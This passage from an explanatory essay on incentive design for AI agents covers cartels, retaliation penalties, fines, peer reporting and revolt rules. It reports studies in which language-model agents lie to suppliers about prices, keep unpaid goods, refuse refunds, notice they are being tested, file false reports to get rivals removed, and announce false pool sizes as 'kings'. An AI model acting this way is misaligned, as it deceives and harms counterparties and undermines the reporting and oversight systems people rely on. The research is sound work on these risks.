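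Such cartels are fragile when scores are separate, because an agent can gain by undercutting the others. Suppose each of the three machines sells one bottle at $2.15 and makes 65 cents. An agent that charges $2.14 and takes all three sales makes $1.92. Under a shared score, it would gain nothing by undercutting, because the extra sales come from the other two machines and the total falls from $1.95 to $1.92. A shared score would therefore make the cartel more stable, and customers would lose the protection of competition. Breaking the agreement means breaking a promise to a rival, but it can help customers, though a one-cent price cut helps them very little. The counts of cartels and broken agreements don't measure how much customers overpaid.

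In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported four Arena games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The solo balances in the table come from separate runs without competitors.

| Model | Arena balance, average of 4 games | Solo balance, average of 6 runs |
|---|---|---|
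| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Outsiders still suffered. All three models deceived suppliers. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Opus 5.5 refused customers' refund requests, and Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Each agent's score was still its own bank balance, so cheating a supplier was as profitable as before, and the absence of cartels probably came from the models themselves.

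The agents also know that the customers aren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were part of the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a later solo round in which Fable 5.2 finished twelfth. The model recognised the test, recalled details from the paper about it, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It is therefore unclear whether the same models would collude at the expense of real customers.

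### Penalising the threat behind a cartel

Sivachandran and Paleja propose a change to the score that makes retaliation costly. Their method, CURB, compares how an agent acts after its rival has cooperated with how it acts after its rival has defected, which here means undercutting. The measure is the total variation distance,

TV = ½ Σ |*μ*(*a*) − *ν*(*a*)|, summed over every action *a*,

where *μ*(*a*) is the probability of action *a* after a defection and *ν*(*a*) is its probability after cooperation. The distance runs from 0, for an agent that ignores what its rival did, to 1, for an agent that never acts the same way in the two cases. If a seller always charges a high price after its rival did, but switches to a low price 80% of the time after its rival undercut it, the distance is ½(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

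CURB subtracts λ × TV from the agent's reward in every round, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, a seller with a TV distance of 0.8 loses 0.4 a round, even when nobody undercuts, because CURB penalizes the seller for being ready to retaliate.

For two agents, Sivachandran and Paleja prove that any agreement that depends on retaliation produces a distance of at least

ε\* = (1 − δ)Δ\*/(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ).

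Here Δ\* is what the punishment costs its victim over time, and *r*ₘₐₓ and *r*ₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a round. Learning then cannot settle on such an agreement if

λ > (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)/(ε\* − 2α),

where α is a limit on how often the method mistakes cooperation for defection or the reverse. Above this threshold, an agent saves more in penalties by dropping the threat than it could possibly lose in reward. Since ε\* is at most 1, the theorem requires a penalty at least as large as the whole range of possible rewards. The penalties in the experiments were smaller, so the theorem does not explain why they worked.

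The guarantee also doesn't cover two sellers that both settle on a high price and never react to each other, because there is no retaliation to penalise. Either would gain by undercutting, but a learner that has rarely tried this may not have learned that. CURB therefore adds invented experiences to the training data, in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival doesn't retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja have no proof that this works in general.

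Sivachandran and Paleja tested the method in a standard pricing game, in which two sellers repeatedly choose among 15 prices. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. The collusion index is 0 if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly would. For comparison, they also trained sellers under two rules that a sales platform could use to favour cheaper sellers, one based on current prices alone and the other on past prices too. They removed the rule before measuring the prices.

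| Training | Average prices of the two sellers | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.81 and 1.82 | 0.88 |
| Platform rule based on current price | 1.45 and 1.72 | 0.07 |
| Platform rule based on current and past prices | 1.52 and 1.57 | 0.04 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.47 and 1.47 | 0.002 |

A λ of 0.05 had almost no effect. At a λ of 0.2, the penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, the invented experiences alone did very little, and the two together almost eliminated it. With three sellers, CURB needed a λ of 0.5 to come close to the competitive result. It also worked in a game where firms choose quantities instead of prices, and it substantially reduced collusion between agents that used neural networks.

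CURB can only detect collusion that relies on retaliation, and Sivachandran and Paleja leave open whether its signal would reveal other kinds. It would miss the collusion between A and B under a shared score. Each dumps downstream regardless of what the other did in the previous round, so the distance is 0 and neither is penalized. In practice, CURB estimates the distance from the last 500 rounds and looks only at the response in the next round, so it could also miss a later punishment, or a threat so effective that nobody ever undercuts.

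CURB can also penalise behaviour that helps outsiders. Opus 5 cut its price to $2.14 because GPT-5.6 Sol had done so, as any competitor would, but CURB would count this as retaliation. In the pond example, ending retaliation would send both producers back to dumping in the pond, where welfare is 10. Welfare would rise from 2 if they had agreed to dump downstream, but fall from 12 if they had agreed to stay clean.

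Sivachandran and Paleja define collusion as harmful to a third party, and suggest that the designer choose which actions count as defection so that CURB penalises only harmful agreements. To do this, the designer must already know that the third party exists and what harms it. The agents' owners must also accept a rule that lowers their profits.

### Adding outsiders' future results to the score

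A designer who knows who the outsiders are can put their results into the score directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, worked out an early version of this for a single learning agent that shares its surroundings with people who come after it. Their example is a shared student kitchen. The agent receives its ordinary reward while it works. When it finishes, it also receives a reward for the state in which it leaves the kitchen:

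*r*′ = α₁*r*₁ before the last step, and

*r*′ = α₁*r*₁ + γα₂*F* at the last step.

In this formula, *r*₁ is the agent's own reward and γ is the discount factor, written δ above. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's future results count, respectively. If α₂ is 0, only the agent's own reward counts.

The designer may not know who will come next or what they will want. *F* therefore uses a list of possible value functions *V*, each with a probability *P*(*V*). A value function gives the total reward someone could expect from a given state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared three versions of *F* in a test where six agents want to play with the same doll. The learning agent plays first and decides where to leave the doll. In the table, *s*₀ is the starting state and *s*′ is the state the agent leaves behind.

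| Version of *F* | Formula | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Average result | Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*′) | As close as possible to most of the agents |
| Worst result | lowest *V*(*s*′) | Where the agent furthest from it has the shortest way |
| No credit for helping | Σ *P*(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*₀)) | Where it was at the start |

Under the average, an agent can make up for harming one person by helping others. In the doll test, this leaves the sixth agent worse off than if nobody had moved the doll. The third version prevents such trade-offs, because the agent loses reward for making things worse but gains none for making them better. The second version protects only the person who is worst off. If somebody else were at −20 whatever the producers did, dumping waste on C would not change the lowest result, so the agent would lose no reward for it.

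Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that counts how many other agents can still start their tasks, regardless of how much they gain. In one test, five other agents might need a key to collect a package, but not all of them could enter every room. With α₂ at 1, the learning agent left the key in the nearest room, which two of the five could enter. At 5, it chose a room open to four, and at 25 it took the key to the common area, where all five could reach it.

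### Whose results count, and for how much?

A weakness of the average version is that each person's weight depends on how many others are on the list. Suppose A is the learning agent, B stays clean, α₁ is 1, and the list contains only B and C, each with a probability of one half. Dumping in the pond then changes A's score by 4 − 2.5α₂, and dumping downstream changes it by 3 − 4α₂. If α₂ is 1, dumping downstream lowers A's score by 1, but dumping in the pond still raises it by 1.5. A's score matches welfare only when α₂ is 2.

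If the designer adds eight people whom neither action affects, C's loss counts for only a tenth. The weight α₂ must then exceed 3.75 to stop the dumping downstream and 8 to stop the dumping in the pond. A designer who lists everybody to be thorough could therefore make harm profitable again. Giving each person a separate coefficient, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose, avoids this problem.

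Very high weights also cause harm. In one test, the shortest way to an exit ran through another agent's garden, and each crossing reduced the owner's reward by 20. With a weight of 0 on the owner's reward, the learning agent walked through the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walked around. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, because it counted a single crossing by another agent as a loss of 200. The fence forced a third agent to take a longer route.

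In another test, two agents each needed the only key to a workshop. A learning agent with an α₂ of 0 took the key away when it left, so the second agent could not do its job. A small positive weight was enough to make it return the key, and it lost little or no reward by doing so. At higher weights, it also carried materials for the second agent, and their average reward fell because the first agent lost more from this work than the second gained.

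The designer also has to know what other people value. A common shortcut is to have the agent imagine that it will be the next user. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues adapted this shortcut from earlier work by Krakovna and colleagues and compared it with their own method in four kitchen tasks.

When both users had the same abilities, the agent took one extra step to close the fridge with either method. In another task, the next user had a peanut allergy. The agent that imagined itself in the kitchen cleaned for one step, which would have been enough for itself but left the other user unable to cook. The agent that knew about the allergy disinfected the kitchen, which took two steps. In a third task, a tall agent that imagined itself in the kitchen put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter user needed an extra step to get it.

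In most of these tests, the learning agent knew exactly what the next user wanted. Nobody has this information about C or about a vending machine's customers. An agent that is wrong about what people value can harm those it is supposed to help, and different people's gains may not be on a common scale. If the designer asked C about the damage, C would have a reason to exaggerate it, as B did when expecting compensation.

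Prices are an easier case, because a seller that raises its price gains from each customer who still buys exactly what that customer loses. If the score weighted the seller and its customers equally, the agent would gain nothing by charging those customers more, and it would lose score whenever a higher price drove away someone who valued the product at more than it cost to supply. The agent would have no reason to form a cartel, but it would also have no reason to earn a profit, so its owner would probably give customers a lower weight.

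Finally, the agent may try never to finish. The extra reward arrives only at the last step, so an agent that has done damage can put off the loss by continuing to work. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the agent will finish if every step gives it a negative reward, future rewards are not discounted and it has a way to finish that is certain to work. A producer that earns money every round doesn't meet the first condition. Krakovna and colleagues' formula avoids the problem when γ is below 1, because it gives the agent a fraction 1 − γ of the extra reward at every step before the last. If the damage stays the same, these smaller rewards and the final one add up to the same discounted total no matter when the agent stops, so it gains nothing by delaying.

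## Do fines and removal work when agents report on each other?

A designer can also leave the scores alone and punish agents that break a rule by fining or removing them. Punishment requires evidence, and a designer who can't watch every action may have to rely on reports from other agents. But those agents can raise their own scores by getting a rival punished.

### How large must a fine be?

Suppose an agent gains *g* by doing harm, and the designer catches it with probability *p* and then takes *F* off its score. The agent loses *pF* on average, so the fine deters it only if

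*pF* > *g*.

If the designer catches half of all dumping and fines the producer 6 each time, the average fine is 3. While B stays clean, A then earns an average of 7 by dumping in the pond, 6 by dumping downstream and 6 by producing cleanly, so dumping in the pond is still the best choice. Before fines, it earns A 4 more than producing cleanly, so the fine has to exceed 8 to deter it. To make the average fine equal the harm, as a Pigouvian tax does, the designer has to divide the harm by *p*, the probability of catching it, which gives a fine of 10 for dumping in the pond and 16 for dumping downstream.

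Clean producers may sometimes pay fines too, because of a mistake or a false report. If this happens with probability *q*, staying clean no longer saves a producer the whole fine, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*.

If the designer fines half of those who dump and a fifth of those who don't, the fine has to exceed 13.3 to deter dumping, instead of the 8 needed when only dumpers are fined. If both groups are equally likely to be fined, no fine is large enough.

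Removal works like a fine equal to everything the agent would have earned later, so it has no effect in the last round. If A would earn 6 in each later round and the designer catches half of all dumping, A expects to lose 3 per later round by dumping. Dumping gains A 4, so removal deters A only if at least two more rounds follow.

### Paying to punish others

Victims can also punish an offender themselves. In a common experimental design, a player pays 1 to reduce another player's payoff by 3. Nobody receives either amount, so each punishment lowers the players' total payoff by 4.

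If A dumps in the pond while B stays clean, A has 10 and B has 1. B can give up 2 to take 6 away from A, which leaves A with 4 and B with −1. This lowers welfare from 11 to 3, whereas the dumping lowered it by only 1. B recovers its 2 if A then stays clean for one round, because a clean pond is worth 5 to B. Welfare takes eight clean rounds to recover, because each adds only 1 compared with a round in which A dumps.

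When A harms several victims, all of them benefit if A stops, but only the one who punishes A loses points. Each victim would therefore rather leave the punishing to another. *When Punishment Pays* describes this as a second social dilemma, with "second order" free riders who contribute to the group but never punish. Relative scores remove this reluctance but create a worse problem, because a player that gives up 1 point to take 3 from its only rival gains 2 points relative to that rival, whether or not the rival did anything wrong.

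People often pay to punish others. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, tested 1,120 students in 16 cities, using a game adapted from one by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four players each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 while the group gained 0.6. Each player earned 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which players could pay 1 token to reduce another player's earnings by 3.

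Without punishment, contributions dwindled almost everywhere. The average contribution in Boston was 18.0 tokens with punishment and 9.3 without. In Athens, it was 5.7 with punishment and 6.4 without. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of these, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments in the United States and Western Europe, including Fehr and Gächter's, had always found an increase.

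The cities differed mainly in how often players punished others who had contributed at least as much as they had. Cities with more of this punishment had lower contributions (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge probably explains part of this punishment, since players who had just been punished spent more on punishing cooperators in the next round. In the deterrence condition, punishing cooperators raises *q*. As the condition predicts, free riders responded less to punishment in cities where cooperators were punished more.

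The evidence for peer punishment may also be weaker than it looks. According to the review *Punishment*, most studies that found a benefit prevented targets from retaliating, and a meta-analysis covering 18 societies found signs of publication bias towards positive results. *The cost of noise* reports online experiments in which the effect of a punishment was partly random. Players spent more on punishing, but more of the punishment fell on cooperators, and cooperation did not improve.

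### Do language models punish?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar game with a choice of groups. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Every agent also had 20 more tokens, which it could spend on rewards or punishments if it was in the group with sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the recipient. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if all contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished.

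The table shows some of the results, alongside results from people in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
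|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | close to 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

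The two o1 models avoided the group with sanctions more than half the time, and most of their agents free-rode. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could enforce cooperation. Not every reasoning model behaved this way: o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each. All these models are now old, but the free riding fits Kundu and colleagues' finding that newer models defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

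The study gives little support to the claim that punishment keeps language models cooperative. Every model preferred rewards to punishments, and GPT-4o had no free riders even though it hardly punished. Where models did punish, their earnings fell sharply. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so only punishment can lower the group's total. With its average contribution, o3-mini at high effort would have earned about 47.5 a round without any punishment, but it earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished.

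Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, replayed Herrmann and colleagues' game with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5. According to Teo, punishment raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens, but the models' final contributions were lower with punishment at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the middle sizes punished high contributors more than low ones, and the wording of the punishment did not explain this. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but contributions still fell slightly, from 8.0 to 7.5 tokens. Punishing low contributors doesn't help if they don't change their behaviour, and Teo found that these models barely adjusted to earlier rounds even without punishment. The models are small by current standards, so larger ones may respond more.

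Language models may also not see peer punishment as a rule worth adopting. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and wrote rules for their own groups. In 30 runs, they never proposed that agents should pay to punish each other. The simulation or an overseer would have carried out every penalty they proposed.

An older proposal has agents boycott offenders. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a detector to flag agents that broke a rule, such as a limit on harvesting. Agents that followed the rules trained on their own reward minus *B* times the average reward of the flagged agents, where *B* sets the strength of the boycott. In simulations with ten agents, eight of which always complied, the boycott made it an equilibrium for the other two to comply as well. The method depends on the detector and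 on a large majority that complies. When only one agent is flagged, all the others have a relative score towards it with *w* equal to −*B*, so if the detector flags an innocent agent, the others have a reason to harm it.

### When a report removes a rival

On many online platforms, users can report an offender and leave the penalty to the operator. Reporting takes almost no effort, so users have less reason to wait for somebody else to do it, but false reports are just as easy to make.

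Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what happens when AI agents can report each other. They built three simulations, each lasting up to 15 rounds:

- In the marketing simulation, 16 to 64 agents each advertised a product. In every round, 64 simulated users voted for their favourite post, and an agent's reward was its number of votes. The rules came from Meta's advertising standards and banned deceptive claims, among other things.
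- In the chatbot simulation, pairs of agents answered the same request, and the one that won more votes from five simulated users got a reward of 1. The rules came from OpenAI's policies.
- In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents shared a lake with 3,000 fish and could each catch up to 100 a round. The stock grew back over time, but if it fell below 100, the fishery closed for good. The rules came from a United Nations code and required sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

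An agent could report any number of others in a round, giving a reason for each report. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing from then on. The others saw a list of removed agents but did not learn who had reported them.

Half of the agents were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt trained some of the bad agents on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, chatbots or fishing. Earlier research had shown that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The matching good agents trained on good advice and secure code. Ye and Steinhardt used prompts to make the other bad agents. In the mildest version they told the agents to win at any cost, in a second they hinted that the agents could use the enforcement system against competitors, and in a third they told them outright to do this. They prompted the matching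 good agents with encouragement to follow the rules and report violations.

Ye and Steinhardt first used a rule they called Naive, which removed every agent named in a report. The bad agents with the unrelated training broke the platform's rules much more often than the good ones. They also filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote that it would report a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, the platform removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones in both simulations. Ye and Steinhardt saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with another model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

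In the fishery, however, the same kind of bad agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to what an agent gains by removing a rival. In marketing, removing any rival frees up votes, so an honest rival is as good a target as a dishonest one. In the fishery, an agent that takes too many fish breaks the rules and also does the most damage to everyone else's future catch, so even an agent that only wants more fish for itself has a good reason to report it.

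This protection is weak, because removing a moderate fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. Agents with the mildest prompt, which told them only to win, filed many false reports in the fishery too. Within three rounds, most agents had been removed.

Accurate reporting in the fishery also depended on the offence hurting the agents that could report it. In the pond example, A loses 5 when B dumps in the pond and nothing when B dumps downstream. If A is rewarded on its own score, it has a reason to report pond dumping but not downstream dumping, and C can't report anything. If every report of pond dumping led to removal, both producers would dump downstream instead, where it would go unreported.

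### Five rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared Naive with four other rules. All of them remove agents based on reports, but they treat the evidence differently.

Under Checked, a small language model (the verifier) reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reason for the report. The platform removes the accused agent only if the verifier finds a clear violation. Each report requires a check, and an agent whose false report fails can file another in the next round.

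Backfire adds a penalty for the reporter. If the verifier rejects a report, the platform removes the agent that filed it, whether the report was a lie or an honest mistake.

RepVote gives each agent a reputation based on its earlier reports:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of an agent's reports that the verifier accepted and *f* the number it rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. The verifier checks the accused only when that score reaches 2/3. The score then returns to zero, and the platform updates the reporters' reputations according to the result. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but an agent with a poor record has to report the same target repeatedly or needs others to report it too.

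The weakness of RepVote is that true reports can pay for false ones. An agent that files two true reports for every false one can keep its reputation at 2/3 indefinitely. EscRepVote makes each false report more expensive than the last:

*ρ* = (2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

The first false report counts as 3, the second as 6, the third as 9 and so on. The next table covers an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, assuming that the verifier checks every report and judges it correctly. For comparison, the middle column counts every false report as 3.

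| Reports so far | RepVote | Every false report counts as 3 | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 1 false | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 2 true, 2 false | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 3 true, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

After two reports of each kind, for example, EscRepVote gives a reputation of (2 + 2)/(3 + 2 + 9) = 0.29. One check then requires three reports from agents with that reputation. As the reports continue, the agent's reputation approaches 0.5 under RepVote, 0.25 with the fixed weight and 0 under EscRepVote.

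Ye and Steinhardt also calculated how many true reports an agent needs to keep its reputation at 2/3 or higher. An agent with *f* false reports needs 2*f* true ones under RepVote, 6*f* with the fixed weight and 3*f*(*f* + 1) under EscRepVote. If it files 300 reports, up to 100 can be false under RepVote, 42 with the fixed weight and 9 under EscRepVote.

Honest agents that make mistakes also lose reputation by the same arithmetic. If 1 in 20 of an agent's reports is wrong, its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.38 after 400. On a platform that runs for much longer than 15 rounds, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose their influence. A newcomer would have more influence than they do, so an agent with a bad record would have a reason to return under a new name if the platform allowed it.

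### Which rule removed the right agents?

Ye and Steinhardt compared the rules by plotting the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of compliant agents removed over the rounds. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance and a higher score is better. Each score is an average over eight runs.

| Simulation and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
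|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, unrelated training | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, unrelated training | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
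| Chatbot, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, unrelated training | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

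EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first in five settings and EscRepVote in four. Backfire did especially well against agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports, because each false report gave the platform a chance to remove the agent that filed it. But Backfire also had the worst result in the table, 0.72 in the chatbot simulation, where removing agents at random would have worked better. It removed good agents when they filed mistaken reports or when the verifier rejected their correct ones. Under EscRepVote, a failed report never removes the agent that filed it. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend EscRepVote to a designer who doesn't know what kind of bad agent to expect. EscRepVote also needed less work from the verifier than Checked in 8 of the 12 settings.

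Small differences in the table mean little, because EscRepVote's scores shifted in a separate test with only four runs per setting. It scored 3.40 instead of 2.76 against marketing agents with the unrelated training, and 3.13 instead of 3.93 against chatbot agents told to win.

The table also shows only whether a rule removes the right agents, not whether the threat of removal makes agents behave better. The instructions mentioned that a report could get its target banned, but agents received no direct feedback on whether the verifier had accepted their reports, so they had little chance to learn that a false report could hurt them.

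Agents that did understand the rules might respond in ways a designer wouldn't want. Suppose 16 marketing agents share the votes equally, and each would earn *L* over the remaining rounds. Removing one of them gives each of the other 15 an extra *L*/15. Under Backfire, a reporter gains *L*/15 if the verifier accepts its report and loses *L* if the verifier rejects it. If *a* is the chance of acceptance, reporting pays only if

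*a* × *L*/15 > (1 − *a*) × *L*,

which means that *a* must exceed 15/16, or about 94%. This applies to true reports as well as false ones. If the verifier accepts 90% of true reports, an agent that cares only about its own score does better by never reporting anyone. Under EscRepVote, a failed report costs influence but no score, so such an agent can keep filing false reports as long as they have any chance of success.

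Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and that a sophisticated adversary could try to fool the verifier, which their experiments did not cover. They analyze reputations one agent at a time and assume a fixed mix of true and false reports, so their analysis leaves out agents that adapt to their current reputation or work together.

They also note that many violations may go unreported because reporting is voluntary. One of their suggestions is a small bonus for each report that the verifier confirms. In the pond example, this bonus would give each producer a reason to report the other for dumping downstream, even though the dumping harms neither of them.

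## Can the threat of revolt restrain a powerful agent?

Fines and removal work only if someone is strong enough to impose them, and an agent that controls a shared resource may be too powerful for either. The agents it harms might still be able to ruin the game for everyone, including that agent. A revolt rule builds this possibility into the scoring by letting the harmed agents end the game or erase everyone's score once the harm passes some limit.

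### When the harmed cannot answer

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested what language models do with power over a shared resource when nobody can stop them. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round, an agent can take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever is left then doubles, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. If agent *i* takes *z*ᵢ and *R* dollars remain after everyone has taken, the agent's payoff for the round is

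πᵢ = *z*ᵢ/3 + *R*/4.

An agent that takes $3 more gains 1 from the first term and loses 0.75 from the second, for a net gain of 0.25. Each of the other three loses 0.75, so together they lose nine times what the taker gains. Taking more always benefits the taker within a single round, but restraint earns more over many rounds. If all four take $15 a round, the pool refills every time and each agent earns 20 a round, or 240 over the whole game.

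Borah compared a group of equals with three groups that each had a ruler. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but can take no more than $30. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. A misreporting king can also announce a false pool size before the others choose. Across eleven models, the survival rate (the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds) was on average 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a misreporting king. The table gives the survival rates of six of the models, with five games in each cell.

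| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the eleven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently. Two of the models behaved almost identically when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names, so those words don't explain the result.

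Among these six models, misreporting kings gave a false figure in 94% of rounds, usually one that was too low, so that the others would take less. Recognising the lies did not help the peasants. In a separate test, o4-mini recognised every false announcement, yet its games with a misreporting king lasted 1.2 rounds on average. The peasants could not talk to one another, punish the king or form a coalition. The three of them could still exhaust the money in two rounds. If each took $30, at most $30 would remain and double to $60, and they could take all of that in the next round. But they had no way to agree on this threat or communicate it to the king.

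Borah copied the game from a 2011 experiment by the economists James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which 280 people played in groups of four. Each group played only once, so a king gained most by taking everything. The king could always take at least $30, but the 19 human kings in this version took only $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, Llama's $60.00 and GPT-4o-mini's $72.60. The comparison favors the models, because their kings had eleven later rounds to lose, which gave them a reason to hold back that the human kings lacked.

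### A revolt that ruins everyone

The board game Archipelago lets a colonised population revolt against the players. In Bœlinger's *Game Rules*, the players are European explorers who colonise a group of islands. One marker shows the size of the colony's population and another the level of rebellion. Rebellion rises by 1 whenever a player collects taxes, and by 1 for every citizen whose needs the players fail to meet in a crisis. If the rebellion marker passes the population marker, the islands declare independence, the game ends and everyone loses, unless a player secretly holds the Separatist card, in which case that player wins alone.

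Taxes therefore benefit one player but raise the risk of revolt for all of them. Preventing a revolt creates a similar problem, because in a crisis the players take turns offering goods, and each would rather someone else provided them.

Suppose a designer blocks dumping in the pond and adds a revolt rule. If C's loss in a round exceeds 8, both producers score zero for that round. The table shows the scores of A and B.

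| | B clean | B dumps downstream |
|---|---|---|
| A clean | 6, 6 | 6, 9 |
| A dumps downstream | 9, 6 | 0, 0 |

If one producer dumps, C loses exactly 8, which doesn't exceed the limit. If B stays clean, A gains 3 by dumping. If B dumps, A does better by staying clean, because both producers would lose everything if a second load were dumped. At equilibrium, one producer dumps and earns 9 while the other stays clean and earns 6. Welfare is 7, compared with 2 when the designer only blocks the pond and 12 when both stay clean. The limit caps the harm but doesn't eliminate it. If the producers can dump part of their waste, each can dump half and earn 7.5, and C still loses 8.

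The rule doesn't determine which producer gets to dump. The first to dump uses up the limit, and the other has to stay clean to keep its own 6. If they choose at the same moment and can't coordinate, there is another equilibrium in which each dumps with a probability of one third. They then set off the revolt in one round out of nine and earn 6 each on average, the same as if both had always stayed clean. The producers gain nothing from the harm, but C still loses 5.3 a round.

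With a limit just below 8, a single load would set off the revolt, so dumping would no longer be profitable. The designer could set the limit at zero, but then any accident would ruin everyone. If small accidents happened in 1% of rounds and the revolt ended the game, the game would have a 63% chance of ending within 100 rounds.

A designer can also keep the limit secret. If A believes that one load will set off the revolt with probability *e*, dumping earns it 9(1 − *e*) on average, so A stays clean if *e* is above one third. A much smaller risk is enough if the revolt also wipes out earlier earnings. After ten clean rounds, A has 60 points to lose, and it stays clean if *e* is above 3/69, or about 4%. The threat of losing past earnings still deters dumping in the last round, when the threat of removal no longer does, but it is weakest at the start, when the producers have earned nothing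 yet.

### When do victims carry out the threat?

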